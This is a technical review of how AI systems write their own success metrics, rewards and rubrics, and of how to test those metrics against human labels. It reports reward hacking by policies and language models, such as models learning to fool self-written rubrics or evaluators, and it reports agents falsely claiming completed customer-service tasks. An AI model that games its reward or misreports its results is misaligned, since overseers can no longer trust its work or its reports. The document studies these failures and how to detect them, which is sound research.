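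Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the most important use of the remaining uncertainty to be deciding what to ask the designer. Disagreement among the drafted metrics is useful in the same way. LEARN-Opt's council resolves it by voting, but the system could also ask the person, for example, whether the cabinet door should still be open at the end.

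## Policies that scored well and missed the goal

Selection favours policies that exploit a metric's errors, so a search with a flawed metric should sometimes return a policy that scores high but behaves wrongly. Researchers documented several such policies in 2026. Only one of the studies below audited success checks that a language model had written as code. In the others, what failed was a human metric, a model judge or the training reward, so they are only indirect evidence about self-written metrics. They show which mistakes are easy to make, but not how often a language model makes them.

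### Disappearances counted as defeats

The direct evidence comes from *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026). In this system, a language model invents skills for an agent to learn, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, and writes a Python program with a success condition for each. The program takes the current and previous game states and gives a reward when the condition holds. The agent trains on these rewards alone, so the success check is also the training reward.

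Bornemann and colleagues audited the checks by hand. They paired each accepted skill with a verified check for the same goal, ran a fixed policy on each skill for at least 150 episodes, and compared how often the skill's own check and the verified one reported success. In Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional game of gathering, crafting and fighting, 9.6% of the accepted skills had a faulty check. They found none in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world with keys and doors, or in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen.

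All the faulty checks were for skills that involve defeating a creature. The generated code counted a creature as defeated when it disappeared, but the game also removes creatures that are outside the agent's field of view, so a check could pass without a fight. A record of the agent's attacks, or of the creature's health and distance just before it disappeared, would have shown which defeats were false.

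The system has two safeguards that could have caught this. A language model reviews each program for correctness, and a copy of the agent then has to improve its success rate on the skill by more than five percentage points in a trial. The faulty checks passed both. Such a check may make the trial easier to pass, since walking away from a zombie is probably easier to learn than killing it. A later step revises existing skills, but it mostly picks those with low measured success, so a skill whose check is too easy to pass is less likely to be revised.

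The agent was poor at fighting. According to the game's own achievement records, it defeated a zombie in 13.5% of episodes, while agents trained with two older methods did so in 97.3% and 86.3%. The faulty checks would explain this, but Bornemann and colleagues don't draw the connection. Other explanations are possible, since the agent also never placed a stone or woke up from sleep, and neither involves a creature.

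The errors were probably confined to creatures because a defeat is an event, which a program has to infer from the difference between two states unless the game keeps a record. Whether the agent has a pickaxe or a drawer is open can be read from the current state alone. Bornemann and colleagues had removed all references to the official achievements, which include defeating a zombie, from the material the model could read. In a larger version of the game, model-written programs used a counter of monsters killed. Giving a model access to such records looks like an easy way to prevent this kind of mistake.

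The zeros for the other two environments are encouraging but not conclusive. The audit compared success rates under a single policy, so it would miss a check that is wrong only in situations that policy never reached, as well as false positives and false negatives that cancelled out.

### Near misses that a model judge accepts

Model judges misread events too. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The video ended with the robot holding the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully pulled a drawer open. Simple measurements, such as whether the gripper had opened and whether the monkey was motionless at the end, would have settled the first case.

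An agent can learn to exploit errors in its reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on an assembly task with only a vision-language model's yes-or-no outputs as its reward. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task because the vision-language model often output "yes" too early.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a judge perceives with true success. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly by perceiving success where there was none, after the agent found behaviour that looked like progress. A model trained for the job recognised failure more often but gave rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models missed brief events and misjudged objects that were partly out of view. They also gave moderate scores to robots that were close to the goal or lined up with it but hadn't finished. The robot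 that hovered in front of the socket in the Reward Design Agent's charger example fits this last pattern, with an average score of 0.70.

In all three studies, the judge's scores served as the training reward or were meant to. A reward search uses the judge only to rank finished policies, so these results probably overstate the danger for a search. But ranking can still go wrong if the judge misrates high-scoring policies, which a search has to choose among in its later rounds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares completion ratings with benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. People's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was good or bad. The model judge did about as well as people on poor policies, but its average difference on high-scoring ones was about 0.42.

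### A package thrown to its destination

Some metrics measure whether a policy achieved the right outcome but not how it did so. Lee and colleagues tested their Reward Design Agent on a task in which a humanoid delivers a package. They wrote the instruction for the task, which was to walk to the box, place both hands behind it, and push it smoothly to the target without losing posture.

The benchmark's success check is much simpler. It returns true if the horizontal distance between the box and the target is below 0.1 metres. It does not depend on the robot or on the box's speed or height, so as written it would accept a box in mid-air above the target. The episode ends as soon as the check passes.

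A search with Eureka found a policy that threw the package. An early policy from the Reward Design Agent pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. This policy had a 100% success rate but scored only 0.30 on alignment, which measures how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. Eureka's policy scored 0.28. After several more rounds of visual feedback, the Reward Design Agent's alignment score rose to 0.68.

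The simulator's data would have been enough to detect both behaviours. When a robot throws a box, the box moves much faster than a pushed one would and is far from the robot's hands when it arrives. In one published rollout of the leaning robot, the reward component for upright posture fell from 0.41 to 0.09 within 50 steps, and the one for hand contact stayed well below its maximum during the push. Eureka also receives statistics on reward components, but only those that a candidate reward includes. If none of them measures hand contact, the statistics for a throw and a push can look the same.

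The gap between the two systems also appears in averages over several tasks:

| Tasks | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.42 | Slightly higher | 0.08 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

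Eureka would have come out slightly ahead on the humanoid tasks if success rate were the only measure. The gap in alignment was smaller on the tabletop tasks, perhaps partly because they use the benchmark's official instructions. The charger instruction, for example, only asks the robot to pick up the charger and insert it, so there are few requirements to violate.

The alignment scores come from GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy, four times per video, on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues chose it because GPT-5 had run the search and might have favoured its own results. But both models come from OpenAI, and models often share errors. The Reward Design Agent also used a model's ratings of images to select its policies, while Eureka didn't, so part of its lead over Eureka could reflect biases that the two models share. Human ratings of the same videos would settle this, but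 Lee and colleagues don't report any.

The scale is a little unclear. According to the paper, the scores are ratings from 1 to 5 divided by 5, so the lowest possible score should be 0.2, yet the human-written reward scored 0.08 on the package task. With any plausible conversion, 0.68 lies between "partially correct" and "mostly correct", so the final policy still didn't fully follow the instruction.

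A human-written metric accepted the throw, so the case is only indirect evidence about metrics that language models write for themselves. A language model that read the full instruction might have written a better metric, since the instruction mentions both hands. But LEARN-Opt's analyzers use one measurement each, and the obvious one here is the distance from the box to the target, which a good throw also reduces.

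In the published rollout, the Reward Design Agent's judge described the robot crouching, leaning on the box and never getting it close enough to the target for the benchmark to register success. It still gave the seven subtasks a lenient average score of 0.64. A search can also easily miss how a task should be done when that is most of the goal. In Gran Turismo, for example, most drivers from the fully automated search broke the limits on contact and leaving the track.

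### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a scratching task from Assistax, in which a robot arm has to relieve a patient's itch. One policy from a reward search earned at least 75% of the reference reward, the human-written reward function that comes with the environment. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object. That is enough to cause severe pain, according to a safety standard the paper cites for robots that work near people.

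The simulator's data included the contact force, and the reference reward has terms for it. The reward also has terms for the tool's distance from the target, its orientation and its speed. Because the reward is a weighted sum, doing well on these terms can make up for the force, which is presumably what happened with this policy.

Averaging can also hide a dangerous moment. In a constructed example, a robot presses with 5 newtons for 999 steps and with 3,000 newtons for one. Its average force is about 8 newtons, which looks gentle. Checking the maximum force over the episode would reveal the problem. So would checking another human metric, since the same policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate human preference reward.

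Watching the video is much less reliable. The camera was often too far away for raters to see whether the tool touched its target. In the Assistax clips, about all they could see was that the arm had reached the patient and was holding a plausible pose. They gave these clips an average completion score of 0.45, while the benchmark's average was 0.24.

A metric that the model writes itself doesn't depend on the camera, but it can measure force only if the recorded data include it, which they don't in LEARN-Opt's cabinet task, and if the model includes it in the metric. A task description that only asks the robot to scratch an itch gives little reason to measure the maximum force, although a capable model might add it from general knowledge.

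### Hopping backwards and rocking in place

The reference rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench multiply terms for posture, forward speed and control effort. This makes it harder for good terms to offset a bad one than if the terms were added, because a value near zero in any term pulls the whole reward down. Two of the paper's authors rated clips of 67 learned policies. Nine of the policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, yet the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly.

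The rewards themselves do not separate walking and crawling from other movements. Reinforcement learning often produces odd movements, so the researchers checked whether the learning algorithm was at fault by writing two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the learned policies.

The distance between start and finish would expose the rocking. Whether a speed metric does so can depend on a single operation. Suppose a robot moves forward at 1 metre per second half the time and backward at the same speed the other half. Its average speed is 0. But if the code sets negative speeds to 0 before averaging, the result is 0.5, half the score of a robot that walks steadily at the target speed. (This example is constructed, and the paper doesn't explain how its rocking policy collected the reward.)

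A robot that hops backwards still covers the distance, so detecting this requires comparing its direction of travel with the direction it faces. Speed measured in the robot's own coordinates would be negative for backward hopping. That measure would still not detect circling, as with the ant, so a careful metric needs both that speed and the net distance travelled.

Video works well for spotting the problem here, unlike in the scratching task, and a single clip would have been enough. Of 73 ratings of how natural the humanoids' movements were, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident every time.

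Policies also behaved strangely in tasks they completed. Raters considered 75 clips across all the benchmarks essentially successful, and 11 of these (15%) looked clearly unnatural. The researchers had picked clips to cover a range of scores, so the 15% isn't an estimate of how often a search returns such a policy.

The rewards for scratching, walking and crawling were all written by humans, so their failures aren't direct evidence of whether a language model would write better ones. They do suggest that the difficulty comes partly from the task descriptions, which usually leave out how the robot should do the task.

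### High reward with little success

In the last case, a human metric exposed a faulty reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rewards for small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so 50 steps in any direction added up to a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

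A high reward with a low success rate showed that a policy was scoring well without reaching the goal. Wang, Tang and colleagues added an automatic warning for this, triggered when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The language model then receives the warning and revises the reward function.

The rule also raises false alarms. An agent that has learned to find the key but not yet to open the door is on the right track, but it collects some reward without succeeding, so the rule flags it. In another grid world, switching the rule off raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, though with only three random seeds. The rule doesn't suit tasks such as running, which have no clear point of success.

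A fixed list of common failures seemed to help the model more than automatic warnings about specific ones. In that second grid world, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when the model received only the numbers from the previous attempt, 70.7% when it also received the list, and 86.7% when it received the warnings as well. The difference between the last two rates could easily be chance. In a later comparison, the model also received the list before its first attempt. The benefit of revising the reward afterwards then varied with the task and the model, and none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, a list of known failures is easy to add to a prompt, and a search could also give one to the model that drafts its metrics.

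The warning depends on a success rate that comes from the environment. If the language model had also written the success measure and had counted steps forward as progress towards the door, the circling agent would have had a high reward and success rate, and no warning would have appeared. In CODE-SHARP, where the success check is also the reward, an agent that made zombies disappear by walking away would look successful by both measures.

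## When the system being trained is itself a language model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the policy is the language model, and a rollout is an answer or, for an agent that uses tools, a record of its actions. In arithmetic, the reward function can compare the answer with the correct one. For translation or advice, someone has to define what counts as good, and some systems use a language model to do this.

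### How RLAR assembles a reward

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained models on maths, programming, translation and chat at the same time, and had GPT-5 choose how to score answers to each query. Their system keeps a library of scoring functions, which at first contains only a general-purpose reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. GPT-5 reads the query, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and decides whether any function in the library suits them. If none does, the system builds a new one.

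For tasks that code can check, the system prompts the model to list three to five possible measures. These can be explicit rules, such as an exact match with the reference answer, or standard text metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The system picks one, and the model writes a Python function that takes the query, the candidate answer and the reference and returns a number. For a maths problem, the function might extract the final answer and compare it with the reference. For a programming problem, it might run the candidate's code on test cases.

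For tasks such as chat, GPT-5 instead searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for a suitable reward model and writes the code to run it. The system tests new code by running it and checks a downloaded model's description against its documentation. That documentation can be out of date, and Feng and colleagues warn that someone could also write it to mislead the search.

They trained two models with RLAR and with several other rewards. The table shows average scores over all the benchmarks.

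| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| One general reward model | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 scores every answer | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Measures chosen by people | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR did best on both models and used about a fifth of the GPT-5 tokens needed to have GPT-5 score every answer. Its lead over the measures chosen by people is harder to interpret. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, people chose an exact match with the correct number, which is hard to improve on. Training with that measure raised Qwen's score from 32.0 to 95.3, slightly above RLAR's 93.7, but lowered Llama's from 60.5 to 42.4. Something other than the choice of measure probably went wrong in the Llama run, and the results table doesn't show the spread across repeated runs.

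The code GPT-5 wrote did catch a formatting error that general reward models missed. GSM8K's instructions require a particular marker before the final answer, and a second maths dataset requires a different one. When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen with any of three general reward models, it used the second format on both datasets and scored zero on GSM8K. Models trained with RLAR used the correct format for each.

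The study's outside check was strong for maths and programming, where exact matches and unit tests determined the final scores. The maths rewards also relied on reference answers, so GPT-5 wrote the reward functions but mostly didn't have to work out the correct answers. The check was weak for chat, because GPT-5 built the reward system, supplied some missing references and graded the results. Even so, Llama's chat score fell from 69.0 to 67.0 with RLAR, while Qwen's rose from 71.7 to 74.8.

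### Rubrics written by a model

When there is no answer key, a language model can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward of an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = w₁ · s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K · s(c_K, x, y)

Each c is a criterion, w is its weight, and s is the score that a model judge gives the answer on that criterion.

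How much outside information goes into a rubric depends on what the model writing it is given. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 rubric items for each medical or scientific question, and labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One of the methods compared in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives the model only the prompt, so everything else in the rubric comes from the model itself. The model outlines what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, then writes four to seven questions that a judge can check one by one.

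Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, had a single model, Qwen3-8B, write both the rubrics and the answers. A smaller model with fixed weights applied the rubrics. Training alternated between 50 steps of improving the answers and 50 steps of improving the rubrics. To train the rubrics, the system needs pairs of answers in which one is better, and it can get these without any labels by assuming that the model's current answer is better than one it gave 20 to 100 steps earlier. A rubric then earns

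0.7 × (score of the later answer − score of the earlier answer) + 0.3 if its format is valid.

The assumption is reasonable while training works. But if the answers started to get worse, the system would still label the later ones as better, and the rubrics would come to reward the decline.

Training made the rubrics more concrete. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria about method, such as applying the perimeter formula correctly. The trained model put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144, which is the correct area. A small judge can check a final answer far more reliably than a proof. But the 144 came from the model's own solution, so if the model solved a problem incorrectly, its rubric would reward the same mistake.

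The model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks when trained with these rubrics, 67.5% with rubrics from an untrained copy of itself, and 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The gain over the untrained copy's rubrics comes entirely from the two programming benchmarks, where scores rose from 73.7 to 86.2 and from 58.4 to 68.5. The average on the other ten was slightly lower, and the score on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, fell from 45.9 to 42.2. Self-written criteria therefore helped most in programming, where correctness is clear-cut, even though the training made no use of that clarity.

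Li and colleagues used outside evidence only for evaluation. Besides running benchmarks, they compared the trained rubrics with rubrics that experts wrote for health and research questions. The trained rubrics agreed with the experts' rubrics on which of two answers was better in 58.4% of health cases and 59.3% of research cases, compared with 52.5% and 51.0% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. Random guessing would give 50%.

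Such agreement rates are a poor guide to how well a reward works in training, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. In the EvoLM experiments, a conventional reward model was by far the most accurate at picking the better answer on a standard test, scoring 86.4% compared with 46.0% for the trained rubrics, but the policy trained with it had the lowest average score, 59.7%.

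### Differences from training a robot

When a language model writes rewards for a simulated ant, training changes the ant's controller but not the language model. In EvoLM, the same weights produce both the answers and the rubrics, so training the model on one can change the other. The model could raise its reward by writing easier criteria instead of better answers. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) identifies this risk in a system where the model writes a rubric before answering, and guards against it by also scoring answers with reference rubrics.

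Separate models can also share blind spots if they come from the same developer or learned from similar data. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model that got worse at answering medical questions while its reward rose. A judge from the same family as the model that gave the reward detected the decline but underestimated it.

Language models also often train without a simulator to supply outside facts. Code can be run and some maths answers can be looked up, but a judge assessing an essay or advice has only the text and its existing knowledge to rely on.

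The criteria also usually serve as the training reward, as in CODE-SHARP, instead of only ranking finished policies. The model therefore has hundreds of training steps in which to exploit flaws in the criteria.

### Judges that credit failed agents

A language agent writes the text that a judge reads, so the judge can take a confident claim of success as evidence that the work was done, whereas a robot that fails to open a drawer can't change the drawer's position reading by claiming success.

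*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 recorded attempts at customer-service tasks by agents built on eight models. The benchmark checks the final database to determine whether a refund or booking really went through. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent wrongly claimed success in nearly half of all failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, it did so in 3%. Telecom was the only group of tasks with this independent check, so other differences might explain the gap.

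Five language model judges were bad at telling these false successes from real ones. Advani measured this as the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the task. Phrases such as "has been processed" strongly influenced the judges. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached about 0.83 on new tasks, but it had learned from attempts with known outcomes. It would also be a risky training reward, because when Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, classifiers and judges flipped their verdicts in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

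Known outcomes can also improve a rubric. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, using one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the judge. The judge started with a generic rubric and scored attempts whose true outcomes were known. A model then revised the rubric using the cases the judge got wrong, and the system kept the version that best matched the outcomes of a separate set of attempts. The final rubric had five criteria, including that the agent had verified the order and that its tools had returned no errors.

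On new customer-service tasks, the generic rubric passed 9 of 52 failed attempts (17%) and the revised one passed 6 (12%). In one attempt that only the revised rubric caught, the agent reported a successful booking after the booking tool had returned a payment error. The improvement is a third, not about half as Quinn and colleagues describe it. It rests on three attempts, and three disagreements would all favor the same rubric by chance about a quarter of the time. In an online shopping task, the revised rubric made almost no difference, passing 22 of 47 failures instead of 23.

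Each judge passed only two of the ten attempts that had succeeded. The judge with the revised rubric therefore passed eight attempts in total, six of which had failed. Quinn and colleagues used it only for evaluation, but as a training reward it would have given three quarters of its credit to failed attempts. With the generic rubric, nine elevenths of the credit would have gone to failed attempts.

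Making the model revise its criteria in response to specific mistakes worked better than showing it examples labelled with real outcomes. When the researchers kept the generic rubric and added four labelled examples to the judge's prompt, the judge passed 17 of the 52 failures.

### When the model's own score rises and accuracy falls

Even without training, a model's scores for its own output can rise while the output moves away from the real goal. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites 2024 work by Pan and others on this drift in loops where a model repeatedly judges and rewrites its output. The model's weights never change, so the drift comes entirely from revising the text to suit its own judgement.

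Training can make the effect much stronger. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution whose final answer matched the most common one received a reward of 1. The researchers chose this criterion, but the model supplied the answers used for grading. If 20 of the 32 solutions gave the same wrong answer, those 20 were rewarded and any correct solution received nothing.

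This worked surprisingly well at first. On all three training sets, the model's accuracy on separate test problems peaked at around double its starting value, and on two of them the peak essentially matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third set, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

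A small set of problems with known answers would have shown when to stop training, and Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping one for this purpose. Stopping at that point doesn't fix the flaw in the reward, but it preserves the early gains.

A little outside information during training can prevent the collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward depends on how an evaluator model answers questions about each solution. In a long run where the model evaluated itself, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". When the evaluator received the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, training stayed stable.

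Updating the judge can also help. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports that a model learned to exploit a judge with fixed weights, and that retraining the judge on data the system generated greatly reduced the problem. Adding real data improved accuracy further.

How training uses a score also matters. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses the model's certainty about its own answers as the reward. Maximising this score directly raised accuracy at first and then led to collapse. Using the same score only to weight answers relative to one another gave stable training and better results. A self-generated reward therefore doesn't always fail, at least over the length of these experiments.

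Failures can be harder to notice with rubrics, because the answers still look sensible. In the medical case described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised the answers' coverage of the rubric by five points, while their appropriateness, measured by criteria that the training didn't use, fell by 28 points to less than half its original level. Without a rubric, two judges preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all of them. This weakness comes from adding up points for what an answer includes, so it can affect a rubric whether a person or a model writes it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that using stronger judges to check each criterion reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since an answer can meet every listed criterion and still be less accurate or less relevant.

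### Rubrics trained on real outcomes

One way to prevent this drift is to let the model write the criteria but keep only those that correlate with real success. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model proposes criteria for its own reasoning. A criterion counts only if the solutions that meet it tend to reach the correct final answer. Some solutions must also fail it, so the model can't gain reward from a criterion that every solution satisfies.

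Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such a check in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*. Their agent splits a task into subtasks and hands each one to a new copy of itself. The environment can check whether the whole task succeeded, but the subtasks have no definition of success because the agent invents them. The agent writes a rubric for each subtask before handing it over. The rubric can't change once the work starts, and the same model later applies it.

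To train the rubrics, the system runs the same subtask several times from the same starting point and gets an outside verdict on each attempt. It then compares the rubric's scores for a successful attempt, s⁺, and a failed one, s⁻. Each pair adds a penalty of

max(0, δ − s⁺ + s⁻)

where δ is the margin by which the success should win. With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would give a penalty of 0.1. Lyu and colleagues deliberately avoided rewarding rubrics for success on the whole task. They expected that the shared weights would otherwise learn to raise the rubric scores without doing better work.

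The table shows how often the agent completed the whole task, according to the environment, in two text-based games.

| Reward for subtasks | TextCraft | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail from an outside check | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubrics from the agent, untrained | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubrics from the agent, trained on outside verdicts | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with an added reward for spreading scores out | 65.8% | Not tested |

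Untrained rubrics helped a little in one game and not in the other. Trained rubrics did better in both, and worked better than using the outside verdicts directly as the reward, probably because a graded score carries more information than a pass or fail. They also needed fewer outside verdicts. In TextWorld, calls to the outside judge fell from about 148,000 to 44,000.

The last row shows that adding a reward for spread in the rubric's scores, which requires no labels, lowered performance by nine percentage points and eliminated the benefit of the rubrics. A rubric that ranks every failure above every success can spread its scores just as widely as one that ranks them correctly.

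The outside verdicts on subtasks were most reliable in TextCraft, where a program checks whether the agent has made the required item. In TextWorld, another language model gave the verdicts, but the agent still improved on the environment's own check of the finished task, which neither model could influence by describing the work well. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model in these two games, and they leave open how well the method would work if the outside verdicts were rarer or less reliable.

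## How to test a self-written metric before relying on it

A model's criteria can be trained on outside judgments, and a few dozen of these judgments can also show whether a metric is worth using. A metric written in code is easy to test because it can run on stored rollouts. The first check needs no human labels and can rule out a metric before anyone watches a video.

### Check that the data show what matters

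A metric can't measure what the recording leaves out, so the first step is to list the quantities that determine whether the behaviour is good and find the column or camera view that records each one. For a robot delivering a package, the list might include the box's position and speed, the contact force on each hand and the tilt of the torso. If a quantity isn't recorded, someone has to add it to the recording or accept that the metric will ignore it. In LEARN-Opt's cabinet task, this check would have revealed the missing contact forces before the model wrote any code.

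Brief events can also fall between samples. In the unsupervised searches that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, the model judge receives 20 evenly spaced frames of each rollout. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that is about one frame every 50 steps, so the frames would almost always miss a one-step spike in force. A column with the highest force so far would preserve the spike.

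In Gran Turismo, the game's data on the cars helped a model judge more than video did. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people on 63% of comparisons with video alone, 71% with the data alone, and 74% with both. The people had only video, so the footage showed what mattered, but the model couldn't interpret it as well as they could.

Poor camera views are common on real robots. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 1,117 videos to test 27 models and model-based methods for scoring robot behaviour. They labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task, and about a third of the videos showed only part of what was needed. Nearly every model did worse with a reduced view than with a sufficient view of the same events. None had a way to indicate that evidence was missing, and most of those that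 compared two images at a time still gave scores that indicated progress when the view showed nothing of the task.

The five models with separate inputs for several cameras all did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good view alone. Anyone using a model judge can also give it a "cannot tell" option and include a few clips that hide the outcome, to check that it uses the option.

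### Compare the metric with human labels

The next step is to have people judge rollouts that played no part in writing or revising the metric, and to count how often the metric agrees with them. (Cardenoso and Caarls's test on 150 sets of results used a human metric as the reference, which someone with a new task doesn't have.)

It is usually better to compare two rollouts than to score each one. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated 257 clips on five-point scales without knowing which method had produced each clip. Both rated 24 of the clips for how fully the policy had completed the task. They gave the same rating only 42% of the time, but their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83. They largely agreed on which clips were better but used the scale differently.

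Ma, Subramanian and colleagues randomly chose ten rounds from their searches, each with five drivers and therefore ten possible pairs. Ten people who knew the game each labelled 20 to 30 pairs, and at least two people labelled each pair. The judge agreed with people 74% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79% of the time.

The agreement between people is needed to interpret the judge's figure. Suppose each person independently picks the better driver with probability q. Two people then agree with probability

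q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.785, the measured rate before rounding, when q is about 0.88. Even a perfect metric would match a single person only 88% of the time, and a judge that matches people 74% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. People who watch the same video can share mistakes, though, so the true figures could be lower.

The agreement also depends heavily on the task. The table compares the two raters' completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same clips, both from 0 to 1.

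| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

A low correlation doesn't show which side is wrong. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's reward function rewarded strange movements, while on Assistax, the raters probably gave too much credit because the camera views were poor. Someone testing a metric should therefore examine the individual disagreements as well as count them. The intervals are wide, and two authors who know these tasks well can't represent people in general.

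If a task already has a trusted success check, that check can do some of the labelling. *SEES* audits its generated success checks this way on 18 kitchen tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. The generated and official checks agreed on 97.8% of individual states and on the final result of 95.9% of the 900 rollouts.

The checks agreed on every rollout for 13 tasks, so the roughly 37 disagreements all came from the other five, where they make up about 15% of the rollouts. The per-state errors seem to have been almost entirely missed successes. The generated checks recognised 96.4% of successful states, and their balanced accuracy, which averages the rates for successful and unsuccessful states, was 98.2%. This leaves almost no room for false passes, which are more dangerous than missed successes because a search can select for them.

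The audit has two limits as a model for others. First, official checks can also be faulty, and Song and colleagues found 61 defects in them. Second, all the rollouts came from one existing policy that had never trained on the generated checks, so it had no chance to learn to exploit them.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Agreement between a scoring function and a person is often reported as a trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They designed it for reward functions, but it works for anything that scores rollouts, including a self-written metric. For a set of pairs that a person has compared, it is

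σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the function order the same way.
- Q is the number they order in opposite ways.
- X is the number of pairs that only the function scores as a tie.
- Y is the number that only the person considers a tie.

The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used this version to filter rewards in Gran Turismo.

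Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function assigns 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking of the four options matches the function's on five of the six pairs. The coefficient is the number of matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of pairs, or (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The one mismatch is about whether to risk a crash, so it matters more than its weight in the coefficient.

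Ties matter for metrics that output only yes or no. Suppose a person prefers one rollout in each of 60 pairs, and the metric agrees on 32, disagrees on 8 and ties on 20. The correlation is 24 / 40 = 0.60 if ties are ignored, but 24 / √(60 × 40) = 0.49 under the full formula.

The coefficient helped people in two small studies of 11 practitioners each. In the first, participants chose between two reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the "expert" preferences used to compute the coefficient came from the task's own score, so the study assumed perfect labels.

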